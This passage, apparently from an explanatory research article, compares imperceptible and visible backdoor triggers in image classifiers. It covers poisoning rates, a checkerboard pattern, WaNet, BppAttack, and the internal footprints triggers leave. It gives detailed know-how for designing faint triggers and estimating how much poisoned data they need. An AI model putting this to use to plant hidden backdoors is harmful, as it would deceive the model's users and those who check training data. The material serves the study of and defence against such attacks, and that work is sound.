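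Their triggers were visible patterns, such as squares and checkerboards of 4 by 4 pixels. They also showed that a single neuron can act as an "and", "or" or "not" gate, so hand-set weights could in principle compare two strings of digits. Extracting the digits from the picture is harder. As a colour value rises from 0 to 255, its lowest bit switches between 0 and 1 at every step, 255 times in all. A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, so its response to a single colour value has at most one bend. Following all those switches would take many neurons, whereas ordinary program code can read the bit with one instruction.

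## Can a model learn an imperceptible trigger from altered training pictures?

An attacker who can't access a model's code or weights may still be able to add altered pictures to its training data. Models can learn imperceptible triggers from this kind of poisoning, and in several published attacks the altered pictures made up less than 1% of the training set. Nearly all of these triggers change most of the picture, usually by several colour levels. The kitten trigger changes about 18 of 150,528 values by one level, and a model would probably not learn it through ordinary training.

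### How poisoning works

Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) divide the attack into three stages in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, an early study of hard-to-see triggers. First, the attacker designs a faint pattern, adds it to some pictures and gives them the target label. The attacker then mixes these pictures into the training data. Finally, the victim trains the model in the usual way.

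Suppose the poisoned pictures include a teapot labelled "lion". Early in training, the model gives "teapot" the highest score, so the loss on this picture is large and training adjusts the weights to raise the "lion" score. Making spouts and handles count towards "lion" could raise it, but training on the hundreds of clean teapots would reverse that change. It wouldn't reverse a change that made the trigger count towards "lion", because clean pictures don't contain the trigger. The trigger is also the only feature the poisoned teapots, buses and kittens share, so this one change lowers the loss on all of them.

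A large network can also memorise the poisoned pictures one by one, in which case it fits the training data but the trigger fails on new pictures. Liao and colleagues saw signs of this with a fixed pattern that added ten levels of brightness to one pixel in every block of four. They tested it on small pictures of traffic signs, with 10,000 poisoned copies. The attack success rate averaged 88% when they altered pictures from the training set, but only 51% when they altered pictures from a smaller, separate collection. They concluded that the model needs to see the pattern on varied pictures to learn the pattern itself.

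### When the labels stay correct

A person who checks the training data may notice a teapot labelled "lion". A clean-label attack avoids such mismatches by adding the trigger only to correctly labelled photographs of lions. If the model learns to associate the trigger with lions, it can label a photograph of a kitten "lion" when the trigger is added.

Clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct, are harder because the model can already recognise a poisoned picture of a lion by its mane and face, so it gains little from learning the trigger. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such attacks on CIFAR-10 with only 20 altered training pictures and a limit of ten levels on the change to any colour value. None of the seven earlier attacks held to this limit succeeded on more than about 10% of triggered pictures. The paper's own trigger, a checkerboard that makes alternate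 pixels slightly lighter and darker, succeeded on 95.7%. A model trained on unaltered pictures gave the target label to only about 5% of pictures with the same checkerboard, so most of the effect came from the poisoning.

The 20 pictures were 0.04% of the training set and 0.4% of the target class. In a test on larger photographs, Yang and colleagues altered 520 pictures, or 0.4% of the training set and 40% of the target class. A clean-label attacker has to take all the pictures to be poisoned from one class, so the share of the target class is a better measure of how much access the attack needs.

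### Why few pixels and small shifts are hard to learn

A simple model shows why attackers struggle to make a trigger sparse, faint and reliable at the same time. Suppose the trigger shifts k colour values by d levels each, some up and some down, in a fixed pattern. A detector adds up the values that should rise and subtracts those that should fall. The trigger raises the total by k × d. Without the trigger, the total still varies from picture to picture. If each value varies independently with a standard deviation of s, the total has a standard deviation of s × √k. The separation between triggered and ordinary pictures, in standard deviations, is therefore

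separation = (k × d) / (s × √k) = √k × d / s.

For the same separation, halving the shift requires four times as many values.

The result depends heavily on s. Raw colour values differ greatly between photographs, so 50 levels is a reasonable value of s for them. But neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so s might be only about 3 levels for a detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours. The last column of the table shows the share of triggered pictures that the detector would catch if it gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones.

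| Values shifted by one level | Variation (s) | Separation | Triggered pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 50 (raw values) | 0.12 | 1.4% |
| 36 | 3 (differences from neighbours) | 2 | 37% |
| 150,528 | 50 (raw values) | 7.8 | nearly 100% |
| 150,528 | 3 (differences from neighbours) | 129 | nearly 100% |

The detector needs a separation of about 4.7 to catch 99% of triggered pictures at the same false-alarm rate. With one-level shifts, reaching that separation takes about 195 values if s is 3 and about 54,000 if s is 50.

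This is a toy model. It gives the detector the pattern in advance, whereas a real model has to learn the pattern during training. It also treats pixels as independent, which they are not in real images.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, published a similar calculation. They shift M values up or down by m levels in a random pattern and put the detector's threshold halfway between the two groups of pictures. The success rate is then

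1 − Q((m/2) × √(M/C)),

where Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies more than z standard deviations above its average, and C is the average squared colour value. If all values from 0 to 255 are equally likely, √C is about 147 and plays the part of s.

In theory, a larger picture can carry a fainter trigger. For a 99.9% success rate, Wang and colleagues calculated a minimum shift of 2.94 levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 levels on traffic signs of 224 by 224 pixels. Stored colour values can only change by whole levels, and their experiments used shifts of 4 levels on CIFAR-10 and 3 on the traffic signs. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded on 95% to 98% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 97% to 99% of the traffic signs. These rates were slightly below the predicted 99.9%, even though the shift on the traffic signs was 25 times the calculated minimum, so the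 formula seems to predict the direction of the effect better than its size.

### Why alternating patterns help

The separation of 129 in the table assumes that the trigger changes the differences between neighbouring pixels. If every value rises by one level, those differences stay the same and the photograph is only slightly brighter, as many ordinary photographs are. If neighbouring pixels move by one level in opposite directions, each difference changes by two levels, which is much less common in natural pictures.

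Yang and colleagues turn this idea into a formula that allows for correlated pixels:

separation measure = (α²/2) × δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ.

Here δ is the pattern, α is its strength in levels, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of colour values varies together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to changes that are rare in ordinary pictures. If the values were independent, the measure would reduce to k × d² / (2s²), which is half the squared separation in the toy model.

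An attacker who has no training pictures can't calculate Σ. Yang and colleagues therefore assume only that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and use the same pattern for red, green and blue. The best pattern is then the one that maximises

λ × Σ(gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β × Σgᵢ²,

where gᵢ is the pattern's value at pixel i, between −1 and 1, and λ and β are positive constants. The Σ signs here mean sums, the first over all pairs of neighbouring pixels and the second over all pixels. A squared difference is largest when one neighbour is at 1 and the other at −1. A checkerboard achieves this for every pair at once, so it is the best possible pattern under these assumptions.

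To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on several patterns, each with 20 poisoned pictures and shifts of at most ten levels:

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6% |
| Random pixels fully up or fully down | 4.2% |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2-pixel blocks | 33.9% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.0% |
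| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.7% |

The pattern that shifted each pixel's value up or down at random by the full amount almost completely failed as a trigger. If pixels were independent, it would have been as easy to detect as the checkerboard.

But the theory doesn't explain all the results. Horizontal and vertical stripes have the same score under the formula, yet one worked much better than the other. Yang and colleagues also calculated a pattern from the measured covariance of the training pictures. It reached only 10.2% when they let it differ between red, green and blue, but 93.5% when they kept it the same in all three. A pattern can stand out statistically and still be slow for a network to learn, at least from 20 examples.

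### Why training struggles with exact checks

The checksum triggers in the previous section test whether stored digits match a secret. Program code does this easily, but training makes small adjustments to a model and keeps only those that lower the loss. For some exact tests, no small adjustment lowers the loss until the model has learned almost the whole rule.

In machine learning theory, parity is the standard example of a pattern that can't be detected from only some of its bits. Suppose a picture should get the label "lion" if exactly one of two random bits is 1. The first bit is then 1 in half of the lions and half of the other pictures, so it doesn't help predict the label on its own, and neither does the second. If the label depends on the parity of 36 random bits, knowing 35 of them still doesn't help predict it.

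We can estimate how weak the training signal becomes. Suppose the label depends on the parity of a secret selection from 36 random bits. There are 2³⁶ possible selections. Write each label y as +1 or −1, and let g(x) be how strongly the model's output for picture x responds to a small change in one weight, scaled so that the average of g(x)² is 1. With a squared-error loss, the labels affect the adjustment to that weight only through the average of y × g(x). The parities of different selections are uncorrelated with one another, so if we square this average for every possible selection, the squares add up to at most 1. For a typical selection, the average is therefore no larger than about

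√(1/2³⁶) = 1/262,144.

With N training pictures, random variation in the average is about 1/√N, so the signal would stand out only with roughly 2³⁶ (69 billion) pictures. Parities of only a few bits are much easier to learn, and networks routinely learn the parity of two bits.

Training would have this problem with the grouped checksum of Goldwasser and colleagues, because each parity in a photograph the size of the kitten picture would depend on about 4,181 lowest bits.

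The kitten trigger's rule is different because it compares each of 36 bits with its own secret digit. If the network received those bits as separate inputs, it could learn the rule fairly easily. Each bit would match its digit in all the triggered pictures but in only about half of the others, so each would be a useful clue on its own. But the network receives whole colour values, and extracting their lowest bits takes many neurons, as described in the previous section.

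A network that doesn't learn to extract the bits could still detect the trigger's average effect. Only about half of the 36 values change in any one picture, so the average shift is half a level. That halves the toy model's separations for 36 values, to 0.06 and 1. If the detector raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary pictures, it would catch about 1% to 9% of triggered ones.

Engineers also commonly flip training pictures or crop them at random, which moves the 12 secret pixels. A checkerboard pattern survives either change. For these reasons, attackers usually build checksum triggers into a model, while learned triggers are usually spread over the picture.

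### The designs of 2018 to 2021

The early experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the choice of pictures and patterns affects what a model can learn. Besides their fixed pattern, Liao and colleagues tested a second pattern, computed to push pictures of a chosen class towards the target class. They limited both patterns to changes of at most ten levels. With about 2.8% of the traffic-sign training pictures poisoned, the computed pattern succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though the attacker had neither the original training data nor the model. The fixed pattern succeeded only 48% of the time under the same conditions.

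The same fixed pattern worked far better on handwritten digits. Ten poisoned pictures were enough for a success rate of nearly 100%, with a change that Liao and colleagues describe as the smallest value, 1, apparently one level on the 0 to 255 scale they use elsewhere. Unlike most of a kitten photograph, the digits' backgrounds are uniform, so in the toy model s is close to zero there and even a tiny shift stands out.

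In a 2019 attack that hid triggers in the lowest bits of colour values, Li and colleagues used the word "Apple" written 100 times. At eight bits per letter, the 500 letters need 4,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 colour values, so the message fills every lowest bit and continues into the second-lowest bits. Hiding 36 digits in a large photograph uses a far smaller share of the available bits. Repeating the word also gives the network a regular pattern to learn.

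Shorter messages took far more training. A message of 600 letters needed 11 passes through the training data, while one of 200 letters needed 300, although even 200 letters fill about half of the picture's lowest bits. With the 500-letter message, the attack reached 96.6% on CIFAR-10 after the researchers poisoned 4% of a single class. On traffic signs, they had to poison 22% of a class to reach 95.1%.

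In a second attack, Li and colleagues calculated a pattern that strongly activates a chosen neuron, and added a penalty to keep the pattern small. The penalty limited either the number of changed pixels or the overall size of the change. Models learned the patterns with few pixels in a few passes through the training data, but needed more than ten for the fainter, more widespread ones. The patterns with few pixels were also easier for people to see, since each pixel could change a lot.

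All of these attacks add the same pattern or message to every picture. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced ISSBA, an attack that gives each picture a different trigger. The researchers trained one network to hide a short string in a picture with as little visible change as possible, and another to read it back. The hidden string is the same every time, but the colour changes that carry it depend on the picture. They tested the attack on 224 by 224 pixel photographs of objects and faces, poisoning 10% of the training pictures.

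Later tests suggest that a model needs many examples to learn such a varied trigger. In *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested ISSBA with two network designs on each of two image collections, poisoning only 1% of the pictures. The attack succeeded about 1% of the time in three of the four cases and 87.5% of the time in the fourth.

### Larger photographs and fewer poisoned pictures

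By 2026, researchers had made imperceptible triggers work on large photographs with much less poisoning. Yang and colleagues tested the checkerboard on 100 classes from ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, the size of the kitten photograph. With 520 altered pictures and shifts of up to 16 levels, the trigger succeeded 83.8% of the time. This fell to 50.3% when they reduced the shift to 12 levels, and to 59.2% when they kept 16 levels but altered only 460 pictures.

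On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned picture out of 50,000 gave a success rate of 74.4% with shifts of ten levels. With 20 poisoned pictures and shifts of four levels, the rate was 37.5%. Reducing the shifts from ten levels to four therefore lowered the success rate more than reducing the number of poisoned pictures from 20 to one. Even a four-level shift across the whole picture is a far stronger signal than the kitten trigger.

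In *IU*, the 2026 attack mentioned earlier for its PSNR scores, Lin and colleagues took on the harder task of planting a separate trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which lets the attacker choose any label. They call this a universal backdoor, which differs from the universal perturbations that fool unpoisoned models. A neural network generates the triggers together and gives similar classes related patterns, so poisoned pictures of one class also help the model learn the triggers for others.

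With two poisoned pictures per class, or 0.16% of the training set, the triggers succeeded 72.0% of the time on average according to the paper's detailed results, though its abstract gives a figure of up to 91.3% for rates this low. An earlier attack of the same kind, with visible triggers, succeeded only 0.4% of the time. With eight pictures per class, both attacks succeeded about 93% of the time, so the new design helped most when few pictures were poisoned.

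These triggers had a PSNR of about 30 dB, meaning a typical change of eight levels in each colour value. When Lin and colleagues made them fainter, at 32 and 34 dB, the success rate fell.

Results also depend on the type of network. Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters and are well suited to fine, repeated patterns. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, the checkerboard's success rate was 95.7% on a convolutional network but only 35.8% on a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the picture into patches and compares them. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more training data than CIFAR-10 provides. Three networks already trained on the full ImageNet collection, including a transformer, learned the checkerboard about equally well, with success rates of 79% to 85%.

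### Triggers that are both sparse and faint

The kitten trigger changes very few pixels, and each only slightly. Few experiments have tested this combination. Only one, by Gao and colleagues, appears to have tested it on image classifiers, though there may be others. *TooBad* (2026) also limits the number and size of the changes, but it attacks diffusion models, which generate pictures from random noise.

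Gao and colleagues allowed changes of up to eight levels in 100 of the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, or in 1,600 of the 16,384 pixels of a face photograph. They poisoned 1% of the training pictures. To design the trigger, they used a separate model trained on unpoisoned pictures to calculate which pixels and shifts would most raise the target label's score. They compared this trigger with random noise at random positions and with calculated shifts at random positions. The table gives the success rates on two common convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

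| Positions and shifts | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, VGG | Faces, ResNet | Faces, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both random | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Random positions, calculated shifts | 88.5% | 66.4% | 27.8% | 41.7% |
| Both calculated | 97.6% | 91.2% | 96.2% | 96.4% |

A model can learn a fairly sparse and fairly faint trigger. On CIFAR-10, the calculated trigger still succeeded more than 90% of the time with only 50 pixels, or with shifts of only four levels. People also had trouble seeing it. When 20 participants tried to pick the altered picture out of five, they were right 23% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

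The calculated trigger's pixels tended to lie where the target object would be, such as along the wings and body of an aeroplane. The honest model was already somewhat sensitive to changes there, and poisoning seems to have strengthened that sensitivity. The kitten trigger lacks this advantage because its positions and digits are arbitrary, so its closest match in the table is the trigger with random positions and random shifts.

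On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues made the random trigger work about as well as the calculated one by spreading it over 200 pixels, nearly a fifth of the picture. The kitten trigger covers 12 of 50,176 pixels, or about 0.02%. The random trigger on the face photographs covered a share about 400 times as large as the kitten trigger's and shifted pixels by up to eight levels, but it still failed more than 95% of the time.

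## How do imperceptible triggers differ from visible patches?

A visible patch makes a large change to a small area, while most imperceptible triggers make a slight change to the whole picture. Models learn patches more reliably, especially when the attacker can poison only a few training pictures. Faint triggers are much harder for people to notice, but they can cause at least as much unusual activity inside the model as a patch does.

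### The patches in BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated visible triggers in *BadNets*, first on 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner was dark in every ordinary image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

The single-pixel trigger was tested on all 90 ways of changing one digit into another, such as making the model read a 1 as a 5. Every attack worked on at least 99.9% of the triggered digits, and the error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. One pixel was enough because it was a bright dot in a corner that is otherwise always black. It would be a weaker clue in a photograph with many bright pixels.

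The next experiment used photographs of US traffic signs, which the model sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The backdoored models labelled 90% to 94% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of the 90.0% achieved by the model without a backdoor. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that users might have noticed if they checked each class separately.

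They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it illustrates a practical advantage of patches. An attacker can put a patch on a real object, whereas the kitten trigger requires access to the image file.

### How many pixels change, and by how much?

Triggers can be sorted into four groups by how many pixels they change and how much they change each pixel's values. Gao and colleagues set both thresholds at 10%, so a trigger is sparse if it changes no more than 10% of the pixels, and faint if it changes no value by more than 10% of the scale, or about 25 levels.

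| | No value moves more than 25 levels | Some values move further |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of pixels change | Kitten trigger; the calculated 100-pixel trigger of Gao and colleagues | Patch; single bright pixel |
| More than 10% of pixels change | BppAttack; faint checkerboard | Blended cartoon; WaNet |

The blended cartoon is a picture of Hello Kitty that the attacker mixes into the photograph at one-fifth strength. It changes nearly every pixel, some by almost 50 levels, and people spot it easily. WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, also changes some values by almost 50 levels but is much harder to see. The answers to the two questions therefore describe a trigger's size, but they aren't enough to tell whether people will notice it.

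The single bright pixel covers 0.13% of a digit image, and the kitten trigger's 12 pixels cover 0.02% of the photograph. The main difference is that the bright pixel's value changes by most of the scale, while the kitten trigger's pixels change by at most one level.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, tested triggers between these extremes. They changed one pixel in CIFAR-10 images by 15% to 40% of the scale (about 38 to 102 levels in each colour) and added 1,000 poisoned images to the 50,000 clean ones. They describe the success rate as "quite high" even for the smallest change.

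The toy model in the previous section suggests why. Three values that shift by 38 levels give a separation of 22 if the natural variation, s, is 3. Neighbouring pixels differ more in such small photographs, but even if s is 10, the separation is 6.6, above the 4.7 needed to catch 99% of triggered pictures. The kitten trigger's separation was only about 1 under the more favourable assumption.

The one-pixel backdoor was also imprecise. The trigger still worked at nearby positions, and shifting a neighbouring pixel in the opposite direction activated the backdoor with very high probability. The model had apparently learned to react to a sharp local contrast rather than to a particular value at a particular position. A checksum trigger, however, fails if a single bit is wrong.

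### What makes a patch easy to learn?

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained more than 10,000 backdoored models to find out which features of a trigger matter. They varied the size, position and colour of a square patch, and the poisoning rate, across three image collections and four network designs. The patches were 4%, 6% or 8% of the picture's width and height, so the largest would be about 18 by 18 pixels on a photograph the size of the kitten's.

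Patch size mattered more than the poisoning rate. In one test with 1% of the training pictures poisoned, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% raised the attack's success rate from 40% to more than 90%. With large patches, poisoning more pictures made little difference.

No patch colour or position worked best in every case. On handwritten digits, white patches in the corners worked, but black ones mostly failed because the corners are already black. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, patches worked far better in the middle than in the corners. On the digits and CIFAR-10, small patches worked better in the corners. A patch has to stand out from what normally appears in that place, so its contrast with the surroundings matters more than its colour alone.

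The same study tested two triggers that cover the whole picture, WaNet and the picture-specific ISSBA. With 2% of the training pictures poisoned, the best success rates were 99% for patches, 90% for ISSBA and 59% for WaNet. With 0.5% poisoned, the best rates fell to 50% for ISSBA and 12% for WaNet.

These tests made it unusually hard for faint triggers to work. Abad and colleagues started with networks already trained on other pictures and froze most of the layers, as engineers often do to save time. Frozen layers can't learn to detect a faint pattern. Even visible patches almost never worked on AlexNet, an older network, until the researchers unfroze more of its layers.

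### WaNet: a warp instead of a mark

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. The method places a coarse grid of points over the picture and gives each point a small random shift. It then fills in the shifts smoothly between the points and takes each pixel's new colour from the shifted position in the original. The attacker uses the same shifts for every picture.

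A warp barely changes a plain wall, because the neighbouring pixels already have the same colour. Along the edge of a traffic sign, it can change pixel values a lot, but the result still looks like an edge. In a test with 40 people, participants mistook 38.6% of the warped pictures for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% of the patched pictures and the 50% expected from guessing. The warped pictures they caught most often included a round sign that was no longer quite round.

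The warping attack worked on about 99% or more of triggered pictures in four image collections, with 10% of the training pictures poisoned. Nguyen and Tran found that with ordinary poisoning, the model learned to recognise small pixel-level traces left by warping rather than the warp itself. They therefore also trained it on correctly labelled pictures with other random warps, so that only the chosen warp led to the target label. This requires control of the training process, whereas the *BadNets* attacker can succeed by altering data alone.

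Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in the picture. They report that the changes were so small that models had difficulty learning them with standard training, and they too changed the training procedure.

The toy model's detector relies on each value shifting in the same direction every time. But with BppAttack, a value moves up or down depending on where it started, and with WaNet, the change depends on the edges in the picture. A detector for these attacks has to recognise a certain texture or distortion instead of a fixed pattern.

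### Success rates in the 2026 comparison

Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks on four image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size, but in 100 classes), Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette (ten classes of photographs, which the researchers shrank to 80 by 80 pixels). They used three network designs and trained the models from scratch instead of freezing layers.

The table shows the success rates of three of the attacks on ResNet18, a common convolutional network. The lower poisoning rate was 0.3%, except that WaNet and BppAttack needed 2% on CIFAR-10 because models had trouble learning them.

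| Attack | Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 5% | 100% | 100% | 99.97% | 100% |
| BadNets patch | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| BppAttack | 5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 73.6% |
| BppAttack | 0.3% (CIFAR-10: 2%) | 69.5% | 88.0% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| WaNet | 5% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| WaNet | 0.3% (CIFAR-10: 2%) | 95.3% | 91.7% | 87.9% | 61.0% |

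At 5% poisoning, the faint triggers worked about as well as the patch, except for BppAttack on Imagenette. At the lower rate, the patch worked clearly better, even though the patch attacker had less control over training. BppAttack's success rate collapsed on the two datasets with larger images, but WaNet still succeeded more than half the time, so faint triggers do not always need heavy poisoning.

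On Imagenette at the lower poisoning rate, the WaNet model's clean accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 87.7% for an unpoisoned model, and a user could notice such a drop. When the researchers retrained the CIFAR-10 model at 5% poisoning from different random starting points, WaNet's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, while the rates for the patch and BppAttack varied by less than half a percentage point.

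Gao and colleagues found a larger gap when the attacker could only alter data. With 1% of the pictures poisoned, patches succeeded 94% to 100% of the time across two image collections and two networks, while WaNet succeeded 3% to 48% of the time. The blended cartoon covers the whole picture, as WaNet does, but succeeded at least 98% of the time, so faintness and variability seem to make a trigger less effective than spread does.

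The type of network also affected how well some triggers worked. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the patch worked every time on all three designs. BppAttack's success rate fell from 99.8% on ResNet18 to 59.5% on VGG16 (also a convolutional network) and 3.5% on a small vision transformer. WaNet reached 99.4% on VGG16 but only 22.1% on the transformer, where the blended cartoon still reached 99.0%.

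Transformers already trained on other pictures can learn WaNet. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) planted both a patch and WaNet in two such networks, using a 10% poisoning rate. They trained for 5 passes through the data for the patch and 20 for WaNet.

Faint triggers also succeed less often than patches in newer models that process pictures and text together. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), about 90% of patch triggers succeeded, compared with about 80% of triggers limited to changes of 16 levels. The gap was wider when the limit was eight levels.

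### Measures of the change disagree

Tajalli and colleagues use "footprint" for any measurable difference that a backdoor leaves, and look for footprints in the picture, the model's internal features and its weights. Even within the picture, how imperceptible triggers compare with visible patches depends on the measure. The table gives their Imagenette results converted to colour levels, along with calculated values for the kitten trigger.

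| Trigger | Average change per value | Largest change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 1.0 level | 224 levels | 26.0 dB |
| BppAttack | 2.0 levels | 5 levels | 40.6 dB |
| WaNet | 3.0 levels | 48 levels | 33.3 dB |
| Blended cartoon | 21.5 levels | 50 levels | 20.0 dB |
| Kitten trigger | 0.0001 levels | 1 level | 87 dB |

The patch has the smallest average change and the largest single change of the four triggers that Tajalli and colleagues measured here. A researcher who reported only the total or average change could therefore present a visible square as the subtlest trigger.

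The structural similarity score, SSIM, is no better at separating the patch from the faint triggers. BppAttack scores 0.983, and the patch and WaNet both score 0.981, although people can easily tell a patch from a slight warp. The kitten trigger does well on every measure in the table because it is sparse and faint.

### Why a faint trigger can be conspicuous inside the model

However small the change to the picture, it has to end in a different label. Let h be the list of numbers that reaches the network's last layer. The gap between the two scores is

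score(lion) − score(kitten) = (w_lion − w_kitten) · h + constant,

where w_lion and w_kitten are the last layer's weights for the two labels. If "kitten" is ahead by a margin m, the trigger can reverse the order only if it changes h by more than

m / ‖w_lion − w_kitten‖,

where the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. The size of the change to the picture doesn't appear in this formula. A fainter trigger needs the same minimum change at the last layer, so the earlier layers must amplify it more.

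The patch on Imagenette is about five times as large as the BppAttack trigger by this measure of length, so the network must amplify the BppAttack trigger about five times as much to produce the same internal change. It would have to amplify the kitten trigger about 400 times as much as the patch.

The measurements fit this account. To compare internal features, Tajalli and colleagues used the silhouette score, which shows how cleanly two groups separate. For each picture it is

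(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to pictures in the same group and b is the average distance to pictures in the other group. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap, and a score near 1 means that they are far apart. On Imagenette with 5% poisoning, the score for poisoned and clean pictures was 0.59 for the patch, 0.56 for WaNet and 0.61 for BppAttack. The faint triggers separated the pictures inside the model about as clearly as the patch did.

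Another measure is how much the trigger changes the activity of each channel, the output of one of the network's filters. In the last convolutional layer, the largest change was 15 for the patch, 64 for WaNet and 59 for BppAttack. These figures vary by about 17% between training runs, far too little to explain the fourfold difference between the patch and the other two. When BppAttack failed at the lower poisoning rate, its figure dropped to 0.4. A small change in channel activity may therefore mean only that the model never learned the backdoor.

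*BadNets* also reported unusual activity of this kind. Three groups of neurons in its traffic-sign model were active only when the trigger was present. When the researchers reused the network for Swedish signs and amplified those neurons, accuracy fell much more on triggered signs than on ordinary ones, which suggests that the neurons carried the backdoor.

Karayalçin and colleagues traced how a transformer gathers a trigger into one signal. They took the average difference r between the model's internal activity with and without the trigger, scaled it to a length of 1, and removed that direction from the weights:

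W_new = W − r rᵀ W.

Across 33 backdoored models, this cut the average success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. A single direction was responsible for most of the backdoor's effect. Finding that direction this way requires the trigger, so the procedure explains the mechanism but isn't a practical defence.

With a fixed patch, adding the average difference in activity between triggered and clean pictures to a clean picture's activity set off the backdoor even in the earliest layers. This worked less well in those layers for WaNet and BppAttack, whose changes vary from picture to picture. The model seems to combine the scattered effects of these changes over several layers into a common signal.

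### Footprints of all ten attacks

Tajalli and colleagues also ranked the footprints within each image collection and averaged the ranks. In the table, 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 is the largest.

| Attack | Trigger | Picture | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Blended picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
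| BppAttack | Fewer colours | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Blended picture | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Calculated pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Calculated pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack leaves the smallest trace in the image but one of the larger traces in the model's weights. Grond leaves the smallest trace in the weights because its training procedure restrains channels that become too sensitive. Adap-Patch, which weakens the link between trigger and label during training, leaves the smallest trace in the features. No attack left the smallest trace in all three, even after the researchers excluded models in which the backdoor mostly failed.

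Fainter triggers may not generally leave larger footprints inside the model. Across 76 models, the average rank correlation between picture measures and weight measures was −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.07. There is stronger evidence that measures of the same place, such as the picture or the weights, agree with one another much better than measures of different places. Researchers therefore can't infer what a backdoor looks like inside the model from how well its trigger hides in the picture.

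### Do the results apply to a few shifted pixels?

WaNet and BppAttack alter the whole picture, and none of the ten attacks makes very small shifts to very few pixels. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would learn the kitten trigger. The random sparse trigger that Gao and colleagues tested is more similar to the kitten trigger, and it nearly always failed even though it was much stronger.

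Findings about the internal traces of visible patches don't apply directly to imperceptible triggers either. The amplification argument applies if the kitten trigger works by changing the numbers that reach the last layer. If an attacker instead adds a checksum to the surrounding program, it can be used to replace the label after the classifier has finished. The classifier's internal activity would then be almost the same for both photographs, and the evidence would be in the program's code.

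DFBA is a better comparison for a detector that an attacker builds into the weights by hand. It edits a finished model without training data and routes the backdoor through one channel in each layer. That concentration gave it the largest average footprint of the ten attacks in both the features and the weights. But its trigger is a visible patch, and nobody appears to have made the same measurements for a hand-built detector of one-level colour changes.

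## Would the trigger work outside the laboratory?

The kitten trigger works only if all 36 of its lowest bits reach the backdoor's test unchanged. An attacker who can deliver the exact file to the model could manage this. But most software that handles photographs preserves how they look without preserving their exact colour values, so resizing, compressing or re-photographing the kitten image would almost certainly break the trigger. Triggers that use stronger changes spread over the whole picture can survive some of this handling.

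### Resizing

A typical image classifier takes pictures of one size, so a program resizes each picture first. This may damage the trigger even in the kitten photograph, which is already 224 by 224 pixels. One common routine enlarges a picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps only the middle 224 by 224. This cuts a border 14 pixels wide off the photograph, about 23% of its area, so on average about three of the 12 trigger pixels would disappear. The routine would move the other nine and blend them with their neighbours.

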